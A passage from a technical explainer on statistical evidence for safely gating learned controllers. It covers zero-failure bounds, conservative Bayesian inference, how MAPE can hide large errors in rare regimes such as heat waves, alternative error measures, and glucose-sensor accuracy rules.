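| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

The first row applies to the water-plant software's 50 clean runs, and the last row to the 5,000 clean cycles in its protocol. A rate of 0.06 per cent per cycle would produce an average of three violations in the next 5,000 cycles, which would take about nine days at the software's usual interval of 160 seconds.

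*Safe-SDL* typically calls for hundreds of incident-free operations, but these give only a weak guarantee. After 300 clean operations, the true incident rate could still be 1 in 100. At that rate, a laboratory running 50 operations a day would average one incident every two days. This may be acceptable if an incident means a spilled sample, but not if it means a runaway reaction. To support a claim of a 1 in 10,000 incident rate, the laboratory would need about 30,000 clean operations.

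The number of samples needed becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of self-driving cars. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Following the 3/n rule, a self-driving car's makers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does at least as well.

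After a violation, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which includes the zero-failure formula as a special case. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, illustrate it with 10 failures in 100 trials. At a confidence of 99.9999 per cent, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 30 per cent, compared with 36 per cent from a simpler formula. At the more usual confidence of 95 per cent, one violation in 5,000 cycles raises the limit from 0.06 to about 0.095 per cent. The plant would need about 7,900 cycles in total, with no further violation, to bring the limit back to 0.06 per cent.

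After fixing the fault behind a violation, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) attributes this result to Littlewood and Wright, who started from the assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On that assumption, 5,000 clean cycles give a 50 per cent chance that the next 5,000 will also be clean. Suppose the plant completed 3,000 clean cycles, had one violation, and then completed 5,000 more clean cycles. An engineer who restarted the count after the violation would put the chance of another 5,000 clean cycles at 50 per cent, while one who kept the full record would put it at 38 per cent.

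### Using what engineers knew beforehand

If we start by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, a system must run for 95,000 cycles without failure before we can be 95 per cent confident that the next 5,000 will also be free of failures. Yet engineers usually have some reason to trust a system before they switch it on, such as a simple design or thorough tests. Bayesian inference combines that earlier confidence with the operating record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

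Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The engineers state only P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The calculation then assumes the worst about everything else. Let k be the amount of future operation as a multiple of past operation, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past without a mishap. After a clean record, the probability of a clean future is:

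[P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

The engineers do not know x, so they use the value that gives the lowest result. If P is 0.9 and the future period is five times as long as the past, the lowest result is 94 per cent, at x ≈ 0.69. A fault with this x is rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up in the longer future period.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence in no mishap |
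|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |

For the data hall, an engineer who began 82 per cent sure that the system had no dangerous fault could, after three clean months, be 95 per cent confident about the next three. An engineer who began 92 per cent sure could, after the same record, be equally confident about the next fifteen months. The table also shows that most of this confidence comes from the engineer's judgement before the trial rather than from the trial itself.

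Bishop and colleagues developed the method to decide how fast to enlarge a fleet of vehicles. A growing fleet uses up the permitted amount of operation sooner. With a constant fleet and k = 5, one clean year supports confidence in five more years. If new vehicles enter service at a steady rate, that year supports confidence in only about 1.45 more. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory begins to add ten a month, and the period covered drops to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. The same calculation would apply to an operator installing the same controller in one hall after another, provided the halls were near-identical.

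Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows why the remaining doubt matters. Suppose 90 per cent of new airliner models have an accident rate of 1 in 10 million flights or better, but the other 10 per cent have a rate of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. Strigini adds that a weaker backup claim limits this early risk. If engineers could be sure that even the bad models had a rate no worse than 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Tight limits on a new controller can also reduce early risk in this way.

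The method makes strong assumptions. Each trip or operation must have the same small chance of a mishap, independently of the others. The system, its use and the mix of conditions it operates in must all stay the same. Bishop and colleagues specifically warn against using summer operation as evidence about winter. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault.

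A learned controller fits these assumptions badly. It may retrain every week, and a gate is meant to change how it operates. An engineer also could not justify high prior confidence that a complex learned model has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect such confidence in complex machine-learning systems, but they think it plausible for a very simple safety monitor in a simple environment. In the data hall, that confidence would have to apply to something like an override that restores the fallback controller at 26 °C.

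They also describe a version in which P is the probability that the failure rate is below some small value, rather than exactly zero. This version suits complex systems better, but its predictions can never improve beyond that value. If the engineers choose 1 in 1,000, the calculation will still use a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 after a billion operations without a failure.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates the most cautious confidence for an engineer who suspects that test results come in streaks rather than independently. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run becomes better evidence of long streaks than of a low failure rate. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the fall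 does not occur if the engineer gives the system some chance of being entirely free of faults.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that no set of starting assumptions is the most pessimistic for every question. For example, assumptions that are cautious about the expected failure rate can be optimistic about the chance of meeting a particular limit.

An operating log that lacks detail can cause a similar error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A data hall's log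 that stores only absolute percentage errors similarly omits whether the model predicted too much demand or too little.

### Learning curves and maturity

Another approach estimates how much a model still has to learn. Kalinin gives each model a maturity weight, which rises from 0 towards 1 as measurements accumulate. His controller uses it to discount the model's own estimates of progress while data are scarce. The weight comes from a learning curve that he fits to existing data before the experiment:

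error after N samples = E∞ + (E₀ − E∞) × N₀ / (N + N₀)

maturity = N / (N + N₀)

E₀ is the starting error, E∞ is the level the error falls towards, and N₀ is the number of samples needed to achieve half of the possible improvement. Suppose a cooling model starts at 15 per cent error, levels off at 4 per cent and has an N₀ of 200. After 500 samples, its error is about 7.1 per cent and its maturity 0.71. After 2,000 samples, they are 5.0 per cent and 0.91. An engineer could use such a curve to choose a sample count before the trial begins.

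Maturity would be a poor gate on its own. A second model that levelled off at 6 per cent would also have a maturity of 0.91 after 2,000 samples, but its error would be 6.8 per cent and would never fall below 5. Kalinin warns that a mature model can still have a high error or be overconfident. His weight also depends only on the sample count, so it does not adjust if the model is used in new conditions.

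His experiments, which replayed stored microscope data, support the warning. He compared changes in each model's estimated uncertainty with changes in its error on data it had not seen. For two of the three types of model, these changes had little connection from one step to the next. For the third, a neural network, they were inversely related, so its estimated uncertainty could fall while its error rose.

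### How many samples come from the rare regime

All these calculations assume that the samples represent the conditions ahead. Suppose heat waves fill 5 per cent of the data hall's hours, and the 2,000 validation hours include the same proportion, which is 100 hours. A heat wave lasts for days, so those 100 hours probably come from only two or three episodes of 33 to 50 hours each.

With an autocorrelation of 0.9, those 100 hours carry about as much information as five independent observations. If their MAPE were also 4.5 per cent, with the same standard deviation of 6 points, its upper limit would be about 8.8 per cent. Even this limit is optimistic, because the formula ignores differences between heat waves, such as in humidity or whether a pump was broken at the time.

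Counting whole episodes gives a more realistic measure of the evidence. If the air entering the servers stayed below 27 °C throughout three heat waves, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the chance of a breach in the next heat wave. With two heat waves, the limit is 78 per cent.

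## How can a low average error hide dangerous errors?

Collecting more samples makes an average error more precise, but the average can still hide large errors in rare conditions. A model can be wrong by 25 per cent in every heat wave and still have a true MAPE below 5 per cent, because heat waves fill so few hours.

### Splitting the average by regime

The overall error is the sum, over all regimes, of each regime's share of the hours multiplied by the error in that regime:

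overall error = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + …

Here p is a regime's share of the validation hours and e is the MAPE within it. Heat waves again fill 5 per cent of the data hall's hours. Suppose the model's error is 25 per cent in heat waves and 3 per cent the rest of the time:

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.85% + 1.25% = 4.1%

The 5 per cent gate opens. The engineers then retrain the model. Its error falls to 2 per cent in ordinary hours but rises to 40 per cent in heat waves:

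0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 1.9% + 2.0% = 3.9%

The average error has fallen, although the error during heat waves has grown by more than half. There are 19 ordinary hours for every heat-wave hour, so a one-point drop in error during ordinary hours can offset a 19-point rise during heat waves.

The rarer the regime, the larger the error that can pass. The table assumes an error of 3 per cent everywhere else.

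| Rare regime's share of hours | Largest error in it that passes a 5% gate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 1% | 203% |

In the last row, the model could predict zero cooling demand throughout the rare regime, an error of 100 per cent, and the overall MAPE would still be about 4 per cent.

Retraining can easily produce this result, because most training procedures also minimise an average. Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, studied models that forecast many steps ahead. Minimising the average error across all steps could leave very large errors at some of them. Their method still minimises the average but also limits the expected error at each step. Across nine datasets and eight kinds of model, they found that it could even out the errors while keeping average performance comparable. Engineers could set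 similar limits for each regime, although a very tight limit may be impossible to meet.

The shares also vary by month. If heat waves fill 30 per cent of July, the original model's MAPE for that month is 9.6 per cent. In January it is 3 per cent, so the model would pass the gate then but fail it in July.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

To calculate expected harm, we weight each error by its cost. Suppose a percentage point of error costs $1 in an ordinary hour, mostly from wasted energy, and $100 in an hour during a heat wave, mostly from the risk of damaged equipment and lost service.

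| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary hours' contribution to cost | $2.85 | $1.90 |
| Heat-wave hours' contribution to cost | $125.00 | $200.00 |
| Expected cost per hour | $127.85 | $201.90 |

The retrained model has the lower MAPE, but its errors cost 58 per cent more. Retraining saves $0.95 per average hour in ordinary conditions and adds $0.75 for every dollar that a point of error costs in a heat wave. The original model is cheaper whenever a point of error costs more than about $1.27 in a heat-wave hour, so the ranking does not depend on the guess of $100.

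Harm also tends to start abruptly. If the plant always has the earlier example's 30 kW to spare, and demand in ordinary hours is 250 kW, a 3 per cent underestimate is 7.5 kW, which the spare capacity covers. Reducing the error to 2 per cent saves a little energy at best and makes the servers no safer. In a heat wave, when demand is 400 kW, a 25 per cent underestimate leaves the plant 70 kW short, and a 40 per cent underestimate leaves it 130 kW short.

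For the same reason, even a separate average for heat waves can mislead. A model that is always 6 per cent too low at 400 kW misses by 24 kW, and nothing overheats. Another that is exact for four hours out of five and 30 per cent too low in the fifth has the same average error, but leaves the plant 90 kW short every fifth hour. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) cites a heat wave in July 2024 when the Californian grid operator's day-ahead forecast had a MAPE of 4.55 per cent, low enough to pass the data hall's second gate, but an error of 3,211 MW in peak load.

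Operators seldom have a price for each error, but they can often say which errors they would tolerate. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, proposes asking an impartial decision-maker to rate the acceptability of different errors at different actual values. A regression on the answers then gives the two exponents, a and b, in a simple formula:

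loss = |error|^a × actual^b

MAPE is the special case where a = 1 and b = −1. Coleman compares it with a loss where a = 2 and b = −1, which puts more weight on large areas. He uses three hypothetical sets of predictions for six areas, with true values from 100 to 100,000.

| Percentage errors | MAPE | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in every area | 2.0% | 11.1 |
| 1% in the five larger areas, 10% in the smallest | 2.5% | 2.9 |
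| 3% in the largest area, 2% in the smallest, 1.7% in the others | 1.97% | 18.2 |

The two measures rank the three sets in opposite orders. Coleman warns that forecasters could choose exponents that make their own forecasts look better, so a plant's operators would need to set the weights before seeing any model's score.

His formula treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. He admits that this is a real restriction and gives the example of William Tell, for whom an arrow an inch above the apple is a much smaller loss than one an inch below it.

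### Why underestimates are the dangerous ones

If the data hall's model predicts too much demand, the air is colder than necessary and the plant wastes some energy. If it predicts too little, the plant runs short of cooling capacity and the air entering the servers may rise above 27 °C. A model that always predicts 5 per cent too high has the same MAPE as one that always predicts 5 per cent too low.

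Errors in forecasting power demand have the same asymmetry. Hong and Lee explain that overestimating demand wastes fuel, while underestimating it can force a utility to buy emergency power at more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour or, in extreme cases, to start rolling blackouts. For local networks, *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) weighs the cost of unnecessary control measures against the risk of overloaded equipment.

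If the operators can state the two costs, they can calculate how cautious a prediction should be. Suppose the plant already plans for enough cooling to cover demand in a share q of hours. One more kilowatt of planned cooling is wasted expense in those hours, at a cost of C_over, and prevents a shortage in the others, saving C_under. The best plan balances the two:

q × C_over = (1 − q) × C_under, so q = C_under / (C_under + C_over)

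If a kilowatt of shortage costs 19 times as much as a kilowatt of waste, q is 0.95, and the controller should plan for the demand that the hall exceeds in only 1 hour in 20. If the two cost the same, q is 0.5, and the controller should plan for median demand.

A gate based on mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) discourages engineers from adding a safety margin to predictions. If a model predicted demand perfectly and the engineers added 6 per cent to every prediction, the adjusted predictions would have a MAPE of 6 per cent and fail a 5 per cent gate. They would do better to score the raw predictions and add the margin afterwards.

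A system can operate safely even when its model has a high MAPE. *Capstone* (Yarzada and Torng, 2026) describes software that configures reconfigurable chips to stay under a power limit. Its model of power use has a MAPE of 16.8 per cent, but all eight test programs stayed under the limit because the software allowed for the model's error. This allowance reduced average clock speed by 19 to 35 per cent, depending on the method.

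A model scored only on its underestimates can do well by always predicting too much, which Hong and Lee call "fake safety". In one of their experiments, training that put extra weight on extreme outcomes raised the average overestimate from 109 to 1,862 MW. They therefore report the average signed error and the share of overestimates alongside any measure of shortfall.

### The faults of MAPE

Some of MAPE's problems come from dividing by the actual value, which leaves the percentage error undefined when that value is zero. *Error measures*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, reports that some software leaves out those periods, so the model's predictions for them don't affect the score. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, compared forecasting methods on nine kinds of simulated data, one of which was zero about 70 per cent of the time. They used a different error measure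 for their main results and moved MAPE to the supplement.

The percentage error becomes very large when the actual value is close to zero. If the hall needs only 2 kW of cooling on a freezing night and the model predicts 6 kW, the error is 200 per cent. Ten such hours among 500 would add 4 points to the MAPE and could keep the model from passing the gate, although a 4 kW overestimate on such a night does no harm.

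Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides the model's average error by the average error, on the data used for fitting, of a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. If hourly demand changes by 15 kW on average and the model is wrong by 10 kW on average, the scaled error is 0.67. This measure works when some values are zero, but it still averages over all regimes.

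Percentage errors also depend on where the scale puts zero. An error of 1 °C is 5 per cent of 20 °C. The same error is 2.6 per cent in Fahrenheit (1.8 °F out of 68 °F) and 0.34 per cent in kelvin (1 K out of 293 K). A model of server temperature could therefore pass a 1 per cent gate just because someone changed the units to kelvin. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, point out that MAPE suits only quantities with a meaningful zero. That includes cooling demand in kilowatts but excludes temperature in degrees Celsius.

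Dividing by the actual value also makes errors at peak load look smaller. An error of 40 kW counts as 20 per cent when demand is 200 kW but only 10 per cent when demand is 400 kW and the plant has the least spare capacity. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect on British low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply groups of homes. With each feeder's demand scaled by its recent peak, a widely used type of model called XGBoost had an average absolute error of 0.173 in high-demand periods and 0.112 at other times. Yet its MAPE was lower in high-demand periods, at 20 per cent compared with 28 per cent at other times.

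### How MAPE rewards low predictions

Suppose a customer starts a large computing job on half of all afternoons, and nothing in the data predicts which ones. Demand is 400 kW with the job and 200 kW without it.

| Prediction | MAPE | MAE | RMSE | Shortfall in prediction on busy afternoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kW | 25% | 100 kW | 141 kW | 200 kW |
| 300 kW | 37.5% | 100 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW |
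| 400 kW | 50% | 100 kW | 141 kW | 0 kW |

The prediction with the best mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) leaves the largest shortfall. Predicting 400 kW on a quiet afternoon that needs 200 kW is an error of 100 per cent, while predicting 200 kW on a busy one that needs 400 kW is an error of only 50 per cent, although both are wrong by 200 kW. When the quantity is positive, the percentage error of an overestimate has no upper limit, but that of an underestimate cannot exceed 100 per cent unless the prediction is negative.

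Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, showed that choosing between models by MAPE systematically favours those that predict too low. He proposed using the logarithm of the prediction divided by the actual value instead. Predicting half the actual demand and predicting twice the actual demand then count equally, at 0.69, whereas under MAPE they are errors of 50 and 100 per cent. In his simulations, the logarithm was far better for choosing models when the scatter in the data grew with the values. But it does not make underestimates count for more than overestimates, as safety in the data hall requires, and, like MAPE, it is undefined when the actual value is zero.

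Forecasters have disagreed about how to describe this asymmetry. Hyndman and Koehler's 2006 paper got the direction wrong, as Hyndman later acknowledged in his blog post *Errors on percentage errors*. He also noted there that when the actual value is 100, predictions of 90 and 110 both give an error of 10 per cent, so MAPE is symmetric in that sense. He thinks whether symmetry matters depends entirely on the problem, and that MAPE remains a reasonable choice where it makes sense. He returned to the history in a 2025 article of the same name.

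His point about a fixed actual value is correct, but an engineer choosing a model does not know the actual value in advance. The model has to give one prediction for a range of possible outcomes, and a low prediction then scores better on average. In the data hall, predicting too low is the dangerous direction.

Training on MAPE can build the same bias into the model. According to *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020), MAPE is the most common accuracy measure in load forecasting, and training on it may produce biased forecasts. The paper corrects for this by weighting underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary MAPE, and higher values push the predictions up.

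### What other measures repair

The next table shows the scores of the two models from the heat-wave example, assuming that demand is 250 kW in ordinary hours and 400 kW in heat waves, and that each model underestimates demand by a constant percentage within each regime.

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Weighted percentage error | 4.71% | 4.95% |
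| RMSE | 23.5 kW | 36.1 kW |
| 90th percentile of percentage error | 3% | 2% |
| 99th percentile of percentage error | 25% | 40% |
| Worst-regime MAPE | 25% | 40% |

The weighted percentage error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values. A kilowatt of error counts the same at night as at peak load, and a few actual values of zero don't cause problems. It ranks the two models correctly here, but by a small margin, and both would still pass a 5 per cent gate. It doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and errors in a rare regime still have little effect on it.

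RMSE squares the errors, so it separates the models more clearly. It also works when the true value is zero and does not depend on where the scale starts. However, it treats underestimates and overestimates alike, and it can hide large errors in a sufficiently rare regime. If heat waves filled only 0.5 per cent of hours, the original model's RMSE would be about 10 kW, while its error in heat waves would still be 100 kW. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) reports that such masking occurred in practice because ordinary cases made up most of the sample.

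RMSE also depends heavily on a few observations. Armstrong and Collopy cite a re-examination of a forecasting competition in which 5 of the 1,001 data series dominated the RMSE rankings. This sensitivity is useful for a gate if the few large errors come from heat waves, but a nuisance if they come from a faulty meter.

A percentile shows how large the bad errors are only if it is high enough. Heat waves fill 5 per cent of hours, so the 90th percentile misses them, and the retrained model looks better by that measure. Hong and Lee use the 99.5th percentile of the shortfall, with overestimates counted as zero. Engineers can compare this figure with the plant's spare capacity. In their tests, models with similar MAPEs sometimes needed quite different reserves. A percentile doesn't show how much worse the errors beyond it are, and estimating such a high one takes a lot of data. In 2,000 hours,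 only ten lie beyond the 99.5th percentile, and all ten could come from one hot day.

Worst-regime error is the highest average error in any regime, so good results on quiet nights cannot offset bad ones in heat waves, however rare the heat waves are. But the measure covers only the regimes that the engineers listed, so the average for all heat waves may hide large errors in heat waves with a broken pump. It also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates unless the engineers count only underestimates.

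When a model must pass a separate test in each of many regimes, it can fail by chance even if its true error is low enough in all of them. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, the model's true error is 4 per cent in each of ten regimes, and each measured average has a standard error of 1 point. If the measurements are independent and follow a bell curve, at least one of the ten will exceed the threshold about four times in five, so a gate that required every regime to pass would usually reject this model.

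### When average error is good enough

The best argument for using average error is that engineers can measure it reasonably well with the data they have. When errors are strongly autocorrelated, as in the earlier example, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the average over 2,000 hours, but about 2.6 points for the average over the 100 heat-wave hours among them. A gate based only on heat-wave error would use the right quantity, but it might open or stay shut largely by chance.

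Average error is also the correct measure in some applications. If each point of error does the same harm in every regime, expected harm is proportional to the average error. A building that buys its electricity a day ahead may be close to this case, if every kilowatt-hour of error costs about the same. According to *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016), MAPE suits quantities that stay well above zero and losses that people measure in relative terms, as in finance.

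Even when errors do more harm in some regimes than in others, the average error is still a useful guide if errors rise and fall together across regimes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on demand in 115 Swiss postal-code areas. The methods ranked nearly the same by overall MAPE as by MAPE in high-demand periods, with only the last two changing places. On the British feeders, where demand is less regular, the four methods with the best overall MAPE ranked in reverse order in high-demand periods.

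Engineers can check whether the data hall is a suitable case. When demand is 400 kW and the plant has 30 kW to spare, it can tolerate an underestimate of 7.5 per cent, which is 1.5 times the gate's 5 per cent threshold. A model that only just passes the gate is safe only if its underestimates in heat waves stay within 1.5 times its overall MAPE. The heat-wave error was 6 times the overall MAPE for the original model in the example and 10 times for the retrained one.

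## Where have average accuracy and accuracy in dangerous conditions come apart?

Glucose sensing, power grids, weather modelling and data centres have all had cases where average accuracy was respectable but accuracy in dangerous conditions was poor. Only the diabetes cases involve a gate, because regulators and device makers had to decide when a sensor was good enough to guide or deliver insulin. In the other cases, nobody was using the average to decide how much authority a controller should have.

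### Glucose sensors at low readings

Many people who take insulin wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor that estimates blood glucose from the fluid under the skin. Makers summarise its accuracy by the mean absolute relative difference, or MARD:

MARD = (100/n) × Σ (|sensor reading − blood test| / blood test)

This is the formula for MAPE with a blood test as the actual value. The sensor estimates current glucose instead of predicting a future value, but its average error raises the same problem.

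Glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is usually safe. Insulin lowers glucose, and a very low level can cause a seizure. If the true value is 60 and the sensor shows 110, the wearer may take more insulin or see no reason to eat. An error of the same size is usually less urgent when the true value is 250, because the wearer still knows that glucose is high.

*Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring During Three Closed-Loop Home Studies* (2015) compared 10,647 sensor readings with finger-stick tests in people trying systems that adjust insulin automatically. The last column gives the share of readings that met an international accuracy standard for finger-stick meters.

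| Blood glucose | Share of readings | MARD | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 9.5% | 30.6% | 55.7% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 58.4% | 13.9% | 67.5% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 32.0% | 9.8% | 78.7% |
| All readings | 100% | 14.2% | 70.0% |

The error at low glucose was more than twice the overall mean absolute relative difference (MARD), but it added only 2.9 percentage points to the overall MARD because so few readings were low. If the low-glucose error had doubled to 61 per cent, the overall MARD would have risen only to about 17 per cent.

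The percentages exaggerate the difference, though. An error of 30.6 per cent is about 18 mg/dL when glucose is 60, and an error of 13.9 per cent is about 17 mg/dL when it is 120. Dividing by the actual value makes errors look larger at low glucose, where the danger is, whereas in the data hall it made errors at peak demand look smaller. Even so, an error of 18 mg/dL can make a low glucose of 60 look like a normal 78.

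van Baal, Raess and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and reliability of a continuous glucose monitoring system*, looked only at low glucose. They compared a widely used sensor with bedside blood tests in 92 hospital patients. Some had diabetes, some had an insulinoma (a tumour that releases insulin), and others were having a diagnostic test in which doctors inject insulin to push glucose below 40 mg/dL.

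| Patients | MARD, 54 to 69 mg/dL | MARD, below 54 mg/dL | Readings below 54 mg/dL that were within 20 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin test | 18.4% | 64.3% | 133 of 224 |
| Insulinoma | 11.0% | 39.3% | 44 of 47 |
| Diabetes treated with insulin | 13.2% | 21.5% | 3 of 6 |

The insulinoma row shows that a percentage can make sensors look much worse than they are. Nearly all the readings were within 20 mg/dL, despite a MARD of 39.3 per cent. The sensors did fail in the insulin test, where four in ten readings below 54 mg/dL were off by more than 20 mg/dL, and readings over the whole low range were about 15 mg/dL too high on average.

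Errors were larger when glucose was falling quickly. This could be partly because glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, but a simple 15-minute delay cannot fully explain it. When van Baal and colleagues compared each blood test with the sensor reading 15 minutes later, the overall error hardly changed.

The test is harsher than daily life, and the team considered the sensor acceptable for the other two groups. For people with diabetes, however, that judgement is based on six readings below 54 mg/dL. Three of the six were within 20 mg/dL, so the true share of such readings could be from about 12 to 88 per cent. An earlier study the team cites reported a MARD of 7.6 per cent at low glucose for older versions of the sensor, based on only five pairs of readings.

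### A 10 per cent threshold for dosing insulin

For years, regulators required people wearing glucose sensors to confirm a reading with a finger-stick test before dosing insulin. Researchers looked for an error threshold below which this requirement could be dropped. They could not find one by experimenting on patients, because nobody can set a real sensor's error to a chosen level.

In *Assessing Sensor Accuracy for Non-Adjunct Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, Kovatchev and colleagues (2015) used records from 56 insulin-pump users to replay their dosing decisions with simulated sensors whose average error (MARD) ranged from 3 to 22 per cent. Dangerously low and dangerously high glucose both became more common as the error grew, and the increase was much steeper above 10 per cent.

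That result links average error to harm, a link that few gates have. But it holds only for sensors whose errors are spread across glucose levels much as in the simulation. A sensor with a MARD of 9 per cent but very inaccurate readings below 54 mg/dL could be more dangerous than the threshold suggests.

A MARD below 10 per cent was not enough by itself for a sensor to replace finger-stick tests. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (2016), new software cut the MARD of one Dexcom sensor from 13 to 9 per cent in 2014 with no change to the hardware, but wearers still had to confirm its readings. In December 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a later Dexcom model to replace finger-stick tests for treatment decisions.

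The 2025 *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* gives an expected MARD of 10 to 12 per cent but notes that nobody has set a clear target. van Baal and colleagues cite 10 per cent as the recommended level for insulin dosing, but point out that sensors with a higher MARD can still be useful.

One reason for the disagreement is that MARD depends on who wears the sensor. Suppose a sensor has exactly the errors from the home studies in each range:

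| Time spent low, in range and high | MARD |
|---|---|
| 2%, 40% and 58% | 11.9% |
| 20%, 65% and 15% | 16.6% |

Both rows describe the same sensor, but it looks much worse in the people who most need it to detect low glucose. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* (2026) raises this problem in a critique of a trial of a Chinese sensor. The trial reported an overall MARD of 17.2 per cent from 36 people, and the paper recommends also reporting the spread of errors in each glucose range.

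A sensor's accuracy also changes over its life, which the average doesn't show. In *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, sensors worn on the arm had a MARD of 11.9 per cent on the first day, 7.2 per cent on the fourth and about 8.2 per cent overall. They would pass a 10 per cent gate on their overall average, even though their first-day error was above the threshold.

*Beyond Mean Absolute Relative Difference (MARD)*, a 2025 editorial, argues that MARD leaves out the timing, direction and clinical consequences of errors, and that this is especially serious when a pump doses insulin automatically. One alternative is an error grid, a chart that sorts errors by how badly they could mislead treatment. The 2025 *Consensus statement on standardizing CGM evaluation metrics in Latin America* keeps MARD but asks makers to report it alongside an error grid and the agreement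 rates in a US rule.

### Separate limits in the US rule

FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains that rule. It covers sensors designed to send readings to other devices, including automated insulin pumps, and the agency first applied it to a Dexcom sensor in 2018. The rule has no MARD threshold. In adults, a sensor must instead meet separate requirements in three ranges:

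| Sensor reading | Small errors | Required share | Larger errors | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL | Above 85% | Within 40 mg/dL | Above 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | Above 70% | Within 40% | Above 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | Above 80% | Within 40% | Above 99% |

Accuracy in the low range is measured in mg/dL, which avoids the inflated percentages. More than 87 per cent of all readings must also be within 20 per cent of the blood test.

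The lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval around the measured share must exceed the requirement, so a small study cannot easily pass by luck. To show that more than 98 per cent of low readings are within 40 mg/dL, a maker needs at least 149 independent readings with no larger errors, and to show the same for 99 per cent it needs at least 299.

The sensor in the home studies shows why separate limits are useful. Its accuracy of 78.7 per cent in the high range and 67.5 per cent in the middle range would have narrowly missed the requirements, but its 55.7 per cent in the low range would have fallen about 30 percentage points short. The comparison is approximate because the home studies used a slightly different standard and grouped the readings by blood glucose.

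The rule groups pairs by what the sensor shows, so the low-range test leaves out lows that the sensor misses. Suppose a wearer's blood glucose is 45 and the sensor shows 100. That pair goes into the middle range with thousands of ordinary readings. The low-range test mainly checks whether glucose is really low when the sensor shows a low.

A missed low of this kind counts as a large error in the middle range, but the rule allows a few such errors. If a study had 10,000 independent middle-range readings, about 80 could be missed lows of this kind and the sensor could still meet the 99 per cent requirement. The rule partly addresses this by requiring makers to describe in the labelling the sensor's accuracy by blood glucose range, including below 54 mg/dL, and to state how often alerts miss, but it sets no minimum for either.

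The data hall's engineers could make the same mistake if they grouped hours by predicted demand. A heat wave that the model failed to predict would count among the ordinary hours. Grouping by actual demand would put it among the high-demand hours, where the engineers could see the model's error.

The rule also sets absolute limits that a good average cannot offset. A sensor must never show more than 180 mg/dL when the blood test is below 70, or less than 70 when the blood test is above 180. At most 1 per cent of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the opposite direction.

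### How an insulin pump starts and stops automatic control

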